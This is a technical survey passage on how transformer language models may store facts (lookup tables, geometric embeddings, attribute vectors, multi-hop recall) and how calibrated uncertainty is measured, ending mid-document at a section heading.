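# Graph-structured knowledge in language models and its bearing on calibrated uncertainty

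## What a graph of facts is, and what calibrated uncertainty is

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them millions of factual questions. The answers mostly describe how things are related, for example that Austin is the capital of Texas and that Texas is part of the United States. Many people therefore picture the facts inside a model as a knowledge graph, a network with a point for every thing and an arrow for every relation. Some also suppose that a model needs such a network to judge how likely its answers are to be right. Testing either idea requires exact definitions of "graph" and "judge".

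### Facts as a graph

A fact triple is a fact written as subject, relation, object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A knowledge graph is a set of fact triples in which each entity is a node and each relation is a labelled, directed edge. Specialists disagree about what else the term should cover. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) uses an inclusive definition, a graph of data that accumulates and conveys knowledge of the real world, and allows for rules and schemas added to the graph. The definition as a set of triples is enough here.

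Five triples make a small graph with five nodes:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | state | Texas |
| Austin | state | Texas |
| Texas | capital | Austin |
| Texas | country | United States |
| United States | capital | Washington |

A database that holds this graph gives its users some guarantees, one of which is that each entity has one node. *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, states that a term appearing in several triples is the same term each time. The Texas that contains Dallas is therefore the Texas whose capital is Austin. But as Hogan and colleagues point out, many systems do not assume that different names mean different things, so "Texas" and "Lone Star State" could be two separate nodes until someone links them.

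Each fact also has only one record, because a set cannot contain the same triple twice. If Texas moved its capital to Dallas, an editor would replace (Texas, capital, Austin) with (Texas, capital, Dallas). Every query that depends on the capital of Texas would then reflect the change, including queries the editor had not anticipated.

Finally, edges can be chained to answer questions that need more than one fact. A two-hop question chains two facts, such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A program answers it by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Texas, which does not appear in the question, is the bridge entity. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) has a similar example, in which Bob is interested in the Mona Lisa and Leonardo da Vinci created it, so a query can find people interested in Leonardo's paintings. Graph query languages also let a user follow an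 edge backwards, from Austin to the place it is the capital of, or follow a chain of any length.

The graph above has no edge between Dallas and a mayor. Some databases treat a missing fact like this as false (the closed-world assumption), and others treat it as unknown (the open-world assumption). In both cases, a plain triple is either in the graph or not, with no degree of confidence attached. Some extensions put a number on an edge. An example in Hogan and colleagues gives 0.8 to the claim that Santiago has a semi-arid climate, but that number is a degree of truth (the climate is more or less semi-arid), not a probability that the claim is right.

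### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. In GPT-J, an open model that researchers often study, the list has 4,096 numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each block adds its output to the running vector h:

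h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running sum is called the residual stream. Because the blocks only add to it, researchers can split the final vector into the contributions of individual blocks, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted blend of the information they hold. An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that expands it into many more dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to its original size. According to Barez and colleagues, attention tends to route information, while MLP blocks tend to transform features and retrieve facts.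 With the prompt "The capital of Texas is", attention can carry information from the position of "Texas" to the last position, and MLP blocks at either position can add information associated with Texas. After the last layer, an output head converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, ideally with most of the probability on "Austin".

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token position. Activations change with every prompt, while the weights (the numbers in the model's matrices) stay fixed after training. Stored facts must therefore be in the weights, but most of the evidence about them comes from activations, which show what the weights do with a particular prompt.

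A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers usually then use example conversations and human or automated feedback to tune it into an instruction-tuned model, which answers questions as an assistant. This tuning matters for uncertainty because it can change the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

Four tools come up again and again in studies of what goes on between prompt and answer.

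- A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, for instance whether the city in a prompt lies in Texas. High accuracy shows that the information is there, not that later layers use it. Since a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise, careful researchers keep it simple and compare it with one trained on random labels.
- Patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another to see what changes. If an activation from "The capital of Texas is", copied into a run on "The capital of France is", shifts the output from Paris towards Austin, then that activation carries information that the model uses.
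- Ablation means switching off a component, by setting its output to zero or to an average, to see what the model can no longer do. A lost ability is evidence that the component mattered. A surviving ability proves less, because another component may carry the same information.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call the items features, and many of them match something a person can name, which single neurons often do not. Some features turn out to have no effect on the model's behaviour.

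### Four readings of "the model stores a graph"

People who say that a language model stores a graph of facts can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

| Reading | Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | One can write the model's answers down as a graph | The same object comes back however the question is worded | Answers shift with the wording, so no single set of triples fits them |
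| Decoding | For each relation, a simple map turns the representation of a subject into that of the object | A map for "capital", fitted on some places, gives the right capital for places left out of the fitting | The map fails on new places, or works just as well on subjects of other relations |
| Geometry | Distances between entity representations reflect distances in the graph | Dallas sits closer to Austin (two edges away) than to Washington (three), and the pattern holds across many such pairs | Distances follow spelling, or how often two names occur together, and not the graph |
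| Single store | The model holds each fact once, and every task that needs the fact draws on that one record | One change to the weights alters the direct answer, the reversed question and all the two-hop questions together | The direct answer changes and the other answers do not |

The description reading is the easiest to satisfy. A printed almanac would satisfy it, as would a student who had learned the capitals by rote. Extracting a thousand triples from a model by asking it a thousand questions supports only this reading, because this method doesn't examine the model's internals.

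The decoding reading does make a claim about the inside. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, write the map for a relation R as

f_R(v_S) = W_R v_S + b_R

where v_S is the model's vector for the subject, W_R is a matrix and b_R is a vector. For GPT-J the matrix alone has more than 16 million entries. To score the map, they feed its output to the model's own output head and count how often the top token is the right object. A good score still leaves open whether the map is specific to its relation, so they also applied each map to the subjects of every other relation. Among 47 relations, several maps scored above 0.7 on a relation other than their own, and the team concluded that the maps pick out coarse properties such as "country of" something. If that is right, the model has something like edges but with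 blurred labels, which is less than the decoding reading promises.

Whether facts can be decoded from a model is a separate question from how its entity vectors are arranged. Theorists contrast geometric memory, where training has arranged the vectors to mirror the relations, with associative memory, where the vectors are unrelated and a weight matrix records which ones go together. A model with a purely associative memory could answer every question in the five-triple example correctly and still show no pattern in the distances between its vectors. Co-occurrence is also a confound. Neighbours in a graph of facts tend to be neighbours in text, so a convincing test needs pairs of entities that rarely or never occur together in the training data.

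Unlike a database, a transformer is not built to have a single store, and Barez and colleagues warn that it can represent the same information redundantly, in many components. The single-store reading is the strongest of the four and also the hardest to refute cleanly. Suppose researchers edit the weights so that the model gives Dallas as the capital of Texas, but it still answers "Austin" to the two-hop question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" The model may have a second record of the fact, or the edit may have changed how the model completes one sort of sentence without changing the record. Even a mechanism that experiments have confirmed does not always give reliable control over behaviour, so a failed edit is weaker evidence against a single store than it seems. A successful edit, in which all the related answers change together, would be hard to explain without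 something close to a shared record.

### Storage and access

A graph can also exist without a procedure for following its links. A file of triples, for example, can't be used to answer questions until someone runs a query program over it. The equivalent in a language model would be correctly answering "Which state is Dallas in?" and "What is the capital of Texas?" but failing the two-hop question "What is the capital of the state Dallas is in?"

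A language model can store two facts and still fail to chain them, because it produces each token by running through its layers once, in a fixed order. Suppose it is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If the layers that work out "Texas" come after the layers that supply state capitals, the chain breaks. The model can get round this by first writing "Dallas is in Texas", because those words then become input to the next pass.

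A correct two-hop answer does not show that the model used the bridge entity, in this case Texas. The training text may have mentioned Dallas and Austin together often enough for the model to learn the pairing directly. To show that the model used Texas, researchers have to find its representation in the activations, replace it with that of another state, such as California, and see whether the answer changes to Sacramento. Finding Texas with a probe is not enough because, as Barez and colleagues note, an activation can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

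### Measures of uncertainty

Confidence here means a number between 0 and 1 attached to an answer. It can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens, from how often the model repeats an answer when asked several times, from a probe, or from the answer itself. Confidence that the model states in its answer, in words or as a number ("I'm about 70% sure"), is called verbal confidence.

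Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Of all the answers with confidence 0.7, 70% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort N answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

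ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × | accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ |

The sum runs over the bins, and nᵦ is the number of answers in bin b. Zero is the best possible result. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, since overconfidence on some answers in a wide bin can cancel underconfidence on others. It also depends on the questions, because a confidence score that is calibrated on easy trivia may be poorly calibrated on obscure trivia.

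Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1.0, and random confidence scores average 0.5.

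Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, stress that calibration does not imply discrimination. Take ten answers, six right and four wrong, with one bin for each confidence value that occurs:

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 on the six right answers, 0 on the four wrong ones | 0 | 1.0 |
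| 0.2 on the six right answers, 0.1 on the four wrong ones | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 on five answers, four of them right; 0.4 on the other five, two of them right | 0 | 0.71 |

Giving every answer a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which answers to trust. Giving 1.0 to the right answers and 0 to the wrong ones is perfectly calibrated and also separates them completely. Scores of 0.2 and 0.1 put the answers in the right order but are far too low, which rescaling can fix. The 0.8 and 0.4 pattern is closer to what real models achieve. Of the 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher score in 12, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 2. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 17/24.

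For realistic factual questions, Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers would also withhold 52% of the correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28%. They therefore advise against judging methods by ECE alone.

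Calibration and discrimination both treat answers one at a time. A model is coherent if its confidences across logically related statements obey the rules of probability. Texas has one capital, so confidences of 0.9 that it is Austin and 0.3 that it is Dallas are incoherent because they add up to more than 1. Confidence in "Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin" also cannot be higher than confidence in either half. A coherent model could still be inaccurate, for example by putting 0.99 on Dallas and 0.01 on Austin. A calibrated model could also be incoherent. The flat 0.6 above is calibrated on its ten answers, but if the model also gave 0.6 to the negation of each one, it would be incoherent on all ten.

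Faithful uncertainty means that a model's wording sounds as unsure as the model is internally. Yona and colleagues count a model as internally confident if it would probably give the same answer when asked again. Suppose a model answers "Austin" six times out of ten and "Houston" the other four. "I think it's Austin, but I'm not certain" is then faithful, and a flat "It's Austin" is not, although Austin is correct. A model that answers "Houston" ten times out of ten and sounds sure is faithful but wrong, so faithful hedging can't flag errors the model has no doubt about. Yona and colleagues also review growing evidence that base models have well-calibrated signals that instruction tuning degrades.

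### Two questions

What evidence is there that transformer models contain a graph of facts, and which of the four readings does it support? Do well-calibrated confidence and hedging depend on such a graph?

Whether a system has a graph of facts and whether its uncertainty is calibrated are separate questions, because the definitions allow either without the other. A system that assigns a probability of 0.6 to every answer is calibrated if 60% of its answers are correct, even if it stores no facts. A flawless database contains every node and edge of the graph but produces no confidence scores.

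Graph-structured knowledge could still be linked to these properties, more plausibly to some than to others. Coherence concerns logical relations between statements, which is roughly what a graph of facts would supply, together with rules such as "one capital per state". Discrimination might also benefit if a model could check an answer against related facts. One argument holds that calibration itself requires structured knowledge, but the flat 0.6 is a counterexample for calibration in the bare sense. Even after finding a graph in a model, researchers would have to test for a link by disturbing the relations between facts, leaving the rest of the model alone, and measuring how its confidence changes.

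## Theory of storage: lookup tables and geometric embeddings

Associative memory stores the links between entities in a weight matrix, while geometric memory stores them in the arrangement of the entity vectors. The two differ in how much space they take up, which inferences they allow, and how much of the graph ends up in the model.

### Lookup in a weight matrix

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, treat a transformer's weight matrices as associative memories. They first give every entity a random vector of length 1. They compare two vectors by their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Each vector has an inner product of 1 with itself. Two different random vectors in d dimensions have an inner product of about 1/√d, positive or negative, so they are nearly at right angles. In GPT-J, where d is 4,096, that is about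 0.016.

Each pair to be stored then becomes an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the output vector times the j-th number of the input vector. The memory is the sum of these matrices. To store that Texas goes with Austin and France with Paris, write e for input vectors and u for output vectors, and set

W = u_Austin e_Texasᵀ + u_Paris e_Franceᵀ

Retrieval is a multiplication:

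W e_Texas = u_Austin (e_Texas · e_Texas) + u_Paris (e_France · e_Texas) ≈ u_Austin ± 0.016 u_Paris

Austin scores about 1 and Paris close to 0. The vectors for Texas and Austin have nothing in common, and only W stores the link between them.

Every extra pair adds some noise. By a rough calculation, N stored pairs give each wrong answer a random score of typical size √N/d. With 100,000 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.08, while the right answer scores 1, so the matrix can hold many more pairs than it has dimensions. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar signal-to-noise ratio to measure how much transformers can remember.

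*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that the capacity of such a matrix grows in proportion to d², its number of entries, apart from logarithmic factors. If the vectors had to be exactly at right angles, the limit would be d, so allowing a little overlap greatly increases capacity. The proof assumes that no two inputs share an output, which is true of capitals but not of the "state" relation, where hundreds of cities map to Texas. Without that assumption, the capacity of a single matrix can drop to about d. An MLP block with m hidden units can store a number of pairs proportional to m × d.

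These tables are also easy to learn. Models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little to reduce the loss, a measure of error. Nichani and colleagues showed that a single step on a simplified loss produces exactly the sum of outer products above. Bietti and colleagues proved that training on the usual loss, with the entity vectors held fixed, gives a weighted version of the same sum.

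### Adding the relation

A factual question contains a subject and a relation, and a single matrix cannot combine them. Given the sum of the vectors for "Texas" and "capital", the matrix returns the sum of what it has stored for each, so it cannot give the combination a separate output.

Nichani and colleagues found two ways around this for a one-layer transformer. Their task hides a subject token and a relation token among noise tokens, and the model has to produce the answer. No two relations share an answer, so, for example, no answer is both a president and a capital.

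In the attention-only version, a weight matrix maps "Texas" to the sum of all the answers about Texas, and "capital" to the sum of all capitals. Austin is the only answer in both sums, so it gets the highest score. In the version with an MLP, attention adds the vectors for "Texas" and "capital", and the nonlinear MLP block maps each such combined vector to its own answer.

Either way, the number of parameters has to grow roughly in line with the number of facts, which is S × R for S subjects and R relations. In the paper's experiments, the number of random facts that small models could memorise grew linearly with model size, and attention parameters could largely replace MLP parameters. A matching lower bound rules out any scheme with far fewer parameters, because random facts can't be compressed. However, the bound counts only the weights and assumes that the entity vectors were fixed before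 the facts were chosen.

The same paper shows that a simplified model with many more subjects than relations passes through a stage in training where its prediction depends only on the relation. Asked for the capital of France, the model at this stage spreads its probability over capitals in general, which the paper calls hallucination. This stage appeared in a test with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation. The loss stayed for a while at about log 8, the value for a model that spreads its probability evenly over the eight answers.

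A more recent lookup theory is even less graph-like. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-layer model in which a matrix records how strongly each token supports each possible object, based on how often the two occurred together. The matrix therefore has no entry for a person's full name, and nothing in it corresponds to a node for the person. The first and last names each add some support for the right answer.

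### Entity vectors that mirror the graph

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, report that small models trained on the edges of a graph tend to store them geometrically rather than in a lookup table. In a lookup table, the score for entity v following entity u is Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where Φ(u) is the vector for u and the matrix W holds all the information. In the simplest geometric memory, the score is Φ(u) · Φ(v), so all the information must be in the vectors.

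The vectors tend to line up with certain eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian. This is a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for every pair of neighbours, and 0 elsewhere. For a path A–B–C–D it is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

An eigenvector assigns each node a number so that multiplying the list of numbers by the matrix only scales it by a factor, called the eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives every node the same number, so it can't distinguish them. The next eigenvalue is about 0.59, with the eigenvector (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65). For node A, multiplying by the matrix gives 0.65 − 0.27 = 0.38, which is about 0.59 × 0.65.

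Among all lists whose entries add up to zero and whose squares add up to 1, this one has the smallest total squared difference across the edges. Neighbours are therefore close together and the ends of the path are far apart. B is 0.4 from A, C is 0.9 from A, and D is 1.3 from A. The training data for this graph would contain only the pairs A–B, B–C and C–D. A would never appear with C or D, yet these positions place A closer to C than to D. With random vectors, A would be equally unrelated to both.

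Noroozizadeh and colleagues scale the Laplacian by the number of neighbours. That changes the four numbers to about 0.57, 0.41, −0.41 and −0.57 but keeps their order.

Geometric embeddings encode information about distant nodes because the eigenvectors that dominate the table of neighbours also dominate its powers, which count routes of two, three or more steps. A single coordinate gets the order of the distances right but does not identify the edges exactly. In the first set of numbers, for example, the inner product of A and B is 0.18 and that of B and C is −0.07, although both pairs are neighbours. A lookup table records the edges exactly but contains no information about longer distances.

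### The path-star experiment

To find out which kind of memory a model has, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a task that would be easy with one kind and hard with the other. The task uses a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central root.

The models were 12-layer transformers trained from scratch on two kinds of example. Each edge example was a two-token sequence naming a pair of neighbouring nodes, and together they covered every edge of the graph in both directions. Each path example gave the model the node at the far end of a path (the leaf), and the model had to produce the route from the root to that leaf. A few blank "pause" tokens after the leaf gave it extra computation before it had to answer. Training included 75% of the paths and the rest were used for testing, so the model had seen every edge of a test path but never the whole path.

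The difficult part is the first step away from the root. With 10,000 paths, a random guess at this step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, while every later step has only one way onward. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy on the first step of unseen paths reached up to 100%. This held even for models trained to predict only the first step. Mamba, an architecture without attention, also succeeded. By contrast, transformers that read the graph in the prompt did no better than chance on graphs with 20 paths or fewer.

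A model with only a lookup table should find this very hard. Before producing its first token, it would have to recall the node before the leaf, then the node before that, and so on for up to ten steps. Weights that do this may well exist, but training gets no signal toward them, because a network that has nine of the ten steps right has no lower loss than one that guesses. The number of combinations to search therefore grows exponentially with the length of the path. If there were only four candidate operations at each step, ten steps would allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations.

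Noroozizadeh and colleagues present this as an intuition, without a proof. Most existing theorems on the subject show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn, and that function may not be the one in question. In a supporting experiment, they froze the entity vectors at random values, which rules out a geometry in the embeddings, and the transformer had still not learned the task after 50,000 passes through the data.

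With a geometric memory, the task takes one step. If the nodes of each path cluster together, the model only has to pick the neighbour of the root whose vector is most similar to the leaf's. The trained models had such clusters. A leaf's vector was typically closer to the vector of the first node on its own path than to those of the first nodes on other paths, including on test paths.

The reversed edges turned out to be essential on these large graphs. Models that saw edges only in the direction away from the root failed. Models that saw only the opposite direction could to some extent trace a route from leaf to root, but could not give the route from the root outwards. On tiny graphs a geometry appeared with one direction alone. The team doesn't know whether the reversed edges help to build the geometry or help the model to use it. (Trained models often fail to reverse a fact they know,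 as the experiments on invented facts show.)

The result is weaker on other graphs. In a variant where each path keeps branching, accuracy was lower, especially when the team held out entire branches, but still above chance.

### An unexplained preference

The title of the paper admits that the geometry is unexplained, and most of its argument consists of ruling out the obvious explanations.

A similar clustering appeared in models trained only on edges, which is evidence against one explanation, that practice at finding paths forces the model to organise its memory. After further training on first steps, these models briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths before their accuracy collapsed.

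A lookup table can fit into the model, since small networks with frozen entity vectors memorised every edge of the test graphs under the same training setup that otherwise led to a geometry. It is also no harder to find than a geometry. In wide networks, gradient descent found the table in two steps and the geometry in 100 or more. Compactness doesn't explain why models learn a geometry either. A lookup table grows with the number of edges and a geometry with the number of nodes, but these numbers are almost the same in a path-star graph. The team estimates that the table is at most about twice as large.

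There is a partial answer for a simpler network, which has nothing between its input and output vectors and so cannot hold an ordinary lookup table. During training, such a network gradually filters out all but a few leading eigenvectors, even when it has room for more. This explains the shape of the geometry, but not why a deeper network that already has a working lookup table goes on to develop a geometry as well.

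Which kind of memory forms also depends on the training settings. On a ring of 15 nodes, starting from larger random vectors with a low learning rate produced a purely associative memory. A higher learning rate or more weight decay (a penalty on large weights) restored the geometry. Transformers had messier geometries than the simpler network, and the team suspects that transformers mix the two kinds of memory. The team also accepts that lookup is enough to explain how transformers handle unrelated facts.

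In some of the trained networks, the vectors had a zigzag arrangement, with graph neighbours far apart and nodes two edges away from each other close together. These vectors still encode the graph, but a simple comparison of distances would not show it. A failed distance test in a large model is therefore weak evidence against geometric memory.

### Selecting by relation

A path-star graph has only one kind of edge, but the edges in a knowledge graph have labels, and distance cannot show that Austin is the capital of Texas while Dallas is only a city in it. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometric memory that handles relations. Its setting has N entities and R relations, and each relation is a random one-to-one matching of the entities with each other.

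Their construction puts the facts about a subject into the subject's own vector. Each possible answer gets a code of 6 log₂ N signs, each +1 or −1. Take N = 2²⁰, about a million entities, and R = 8. Then log₂ N is 20 and a code has 120 signs. The inner product of a code with itself is 120, and it is possible to choose the codes so that no two different ones exceed 90, which leaves enough of a gap to identify each answer. The vector for Texas is a stack of eight codes, one per relation:

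Texas = (code for Austin | code for United States | … | 0)

This is the same as adding eight attribute vectors, each zero outside its own block. The last entry is reserved for the relation. The vector for "capital" is zero except for a 1 in that entry, the vector for "country" has a 2 there, and so on.

Attention adds the vectors for subject and relation, and the MLP then selects a block. If the question is about relation j, block number b gets a penalty p = 2|b − j|, and the MLP turns each sign v in the block into

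max(v − p, 0) − max(−v − p, 0)

With a penalty of 0, this gives back v. With a penalty of 2 or more, both terms are 0, so the block becomes 0. A question about the capital therefore leaves only the code for Austin. The MLP contains only a rule for picking the block that matches the relation, and no facts about Texas or anything else.

The length of the vectors in this construction is

d = 6R log₂ N + 1 = 6 × 8 × 20 + 1 = 961

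Doubling the number of entities adds only 48 dimensions to each entity vector. The width of the MLP is also of order R log N, whereas an MLP used as a lookup table for the same 8.4 million facts would need a width of order N × R. This doesn't get around the lower bound of Nichani and colleagues, because they left the entity vectors out of their bound, and here those vectors hold the facts. The table of vectors has a million rows of 961 numbers each, about a billion in all. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar.

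They then trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 entities to see whether gradient descent finds a solution of this kind. With vectors that could change during training, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall with up to 16 relations, far fewer than the 1,153 given by the construction's formula. With vectors frozen at random values, 16 relations took at least 512 dimensions. As the number of entities, N, grew from 128 to 32,768, the dimension needed rose with the logarithm of N for trainable vectors and as a power of N for frozen ones. A linear map for each relation, fitted on some subjects, recovered the attributes of other subjects almost perfectly from trainable vectors but did no better than chance from frozen ones.

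The most direct test of where the facts are stored used a frozen MLP. After training a model, the team fixed all its weights and drew a new set of random facts. They then replaced each subject's vector with the smallest one from which the fitted linear maps would read off the new attributes. The model answered questions about the new facts with what the team calls "substantial accuracy". If the MLP had stored the old facts, accuracy should have been near chance, about 1 in 4,096. It was close to chance when the team repeated the test on models trained with frozen vectors. This indicates that in the models with trainable vectors, the facts were in the entity vectors and the MLP had learned to select among them.

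The two kinds of memory also fail differently when space runs out. With 16 relations and vectors of only 48 numbers, a model with trainable vectors answered 59% of questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave another attribute of the same subject, such as naming the United States as the capital of Texas. The rate was 39% for a model with frozen vectors and similar accuracy, and would be 0.37% for random wrong answers. Nichani and colleagues' half-trained models made the opposite mistake, giving answers that suited the relation but belonged to another subject. The comparison is loose because those models lacked training rather than space, but it suggests that a model's errors carry some information about how it stores facts.

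### Questions with several hops

For questions that chain facts, Ravfogel and colleagues proved a lower bound on the size of a model that has to answer in one go. Let W be the number of bits in its attention and MLP weights, and D the number of bits in one entity's vector. Counting the different ways to arrange the relations gives

W ≥ (R − 1) N log₂(N/e) − (N + R) D

In the example with a million entities and eight relations, the right-hand side reaches zero once each vector holds about 130 bits. This part of the bound implies little more than that the facts must be stored somewhere.

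A second count concerns the number of possible questions. Two hops from a subject with eight relations can end in 8² = 64 places, and naming each takes 20 bits, so a complete list takes 1,280 bits. Either the subject's vector contains this list or the weights have to make up for what is missing. In the same example this gives

W ≥ 155,648 − 136 D

which reaches zero when D is about 1,144, close to the length of the full list. For vectors of intermediate size the bound is probably too low, as the team points out. It is also easy for a large model to satisfy. At 16 bits per number, a vector in GPT-J holds 65,536 bits, so in a case of this size the bound can't explain why a model fails a two-hop question.

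The paper also gives two designs that answer without writing down the intermediate entities. One repeats a lookup in every layer, and the other stores the answers to all possible chains in each subject's vector in advance. If the model may write down the intermediate entities, a single layer is enough. The table shows how the sizes grow in the same example, leaving out constant factors.

| Hops | MLP width with repeated lookup | Vector length with answers worked out in advance | Vector length with written reasoning |
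|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 million | 161 | 161 |
| 2 | 8.4 million in each of 2 layers | 1,282 | 162 |
| 3 | 8.4 million in each of 3 layers | 10,243 | 163 |
| 4 | 8.4 million in each of 4 layers | 81,924 | 164 |

Written reasoning helps because each written word starts a new lookup. In the Dallas example, once the model has written "Texas", the next pass receives the vector for Texas, which contains the code for Austin. A vector therefore never needs to hold more than one entity's facts at once. In experiments with 2,048 entities, one-layer models that learned to write the intermediate steps were almost perfect on chains of up to four hops with 16 relations. Without those steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops and relations rose.

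Both designs that answer in one go store facts more than once. With repeated lookup, the first and second layers' tables both record that Austin is the capital of Texas. With answers worked out in advance, the vectors for Dallas, Houston and every other city in Texas contain the code for Austin. Changing the vector for Texas would correct the direct answer but leave the city vectors unchanged. Of the three designs, only written reasoning uses a single record for both the direct question and the chain.

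### How much of a graph each theory contains

| Reading | Lookup table | Distances between entities | Attribute vectors with a selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Supported | Supported, with some loss of precision | Supported |
| Decoding | Not from the entity vectors | Not tested, as there is only one relation | Supported in small models |
| Geometry | Not supported | Supported in small models | Only where entities share attributes |
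| Single store | One record per direct question | Unclear | One record per direct question, and for chains with written reasoning |

A lookup table contains a graph in one sense, since the matrix W encodes a list of edges. But the entity vectors are random, so a map fitted on the capitals of some places can't predict the capitals of others. Reversed questions also need separate entries, because W maps Texas to Austin and the model has no operation for reversing that mapping.

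In the simplest geometric memory, the inner product of the vectors for Texas and Austin is the same in either order, so one record could in principle let a model recall the fact in both directions. The path-star experiment needed reversed edges, which shows that this does not reliably happen in practice. Moving Austin's vector to change one fact also alters its distance to every other entity, so Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect facts in such a memory to be harder to edit.

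Attribute vectors come closest to a knowledge graph with labelled edges. The vector for Texas is in effect a list of the edges that leave Texas, and the relation picks one of them. Distances between vectors matter much less here. Dallas and Houston would have similar vectors because both contain the code for Texas, but the construction does not require Texas to be near Austin.

### From small models to large ones

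All these results come from proofs about idealised networks or from small models trained on symbols. A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that a large model has them, and a one-layer network that learns them may do so because it has few alternatives.

The data are artificial too. In most of this work, every entity is a single token, every question has the same form, and the facts are random and equally common. In real text, names span several tokens, some facts appear thousands of times more often than others, and many can be predicted from the rest (a city in Texas is in the United States). Random facts are the hardest case for storage, so the capacity formulas may overstate what real knowledge requires. Predictable facts may also lead to a different arrangement of vectors than random facts do.

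Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unclear how to separate the two kinds of memory in a network with many layers. In the small models, the geometry is in the embedding table, where it is easy to find. A large model has to assemble a vector for "New York City" from three or more tokens, so any such structure would have to form in later layers. The two kinds of memory could also work in sequence. Early MLP blocks might look up facts about Texas and add them to its activation, and later layers might then select the one needed to answer the question. A linear map fitted to that activation would recover the capital just as it does in Ravfogel and colleagues' small models, even though the facts came from a lookup table. To tell the difference, researchers would have to trace the attribute back to the weights that supplied it.

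## Models trained from scratch on invented facts

A large language model may have inferred an answer or memorised it, and nobody can check all of its training data to find out which. Researchers therefore invent a graph of facts and train a small model on it from random weights, so that they know every edge the model was trained on. If the edges are random, general knowledge can't help the model guess a missing one, so consistently right answers to new questions must come from inference.

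Most of these experiments test either chaining two edges or following an edge backwards, two inferences that are easy in a graph database.

### Two facts that do not combine

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a random graph with 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 20 edges leaving each entity, for a total of 40,000 facts. Every entity and relation is a single token. With real names in place of the invented tokens, a fact would read "Dallas, state, Texas". A two-hop question would read "Dallas, state, capital", which the model must complete with "Austin" without first writing "Texas".

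The training data for their 8-layer transformer contained all 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. Those questions drew on only 38,000 of the facts. Call these facts practised, and call the other 2,000, which the model saw only on their own, isolated. The team then tested the model on new two-hop questions of four types:

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
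| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near 0% | 84% |

(The looped model is a repair that comes up below.)

The standard model first memorised its training questions. Much later, it began to answer new combinations of practised facts, a delayed kind of learning known as grokking. It learned to answer questions that began with an isolated fact later still, but its performance on questions that ended with one had not improved even after 3.5 million training steps. The model could recall all the isolated facts when asked directly, so it had stored them but could not use them as a second hop.

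### One representation for the bridge entity

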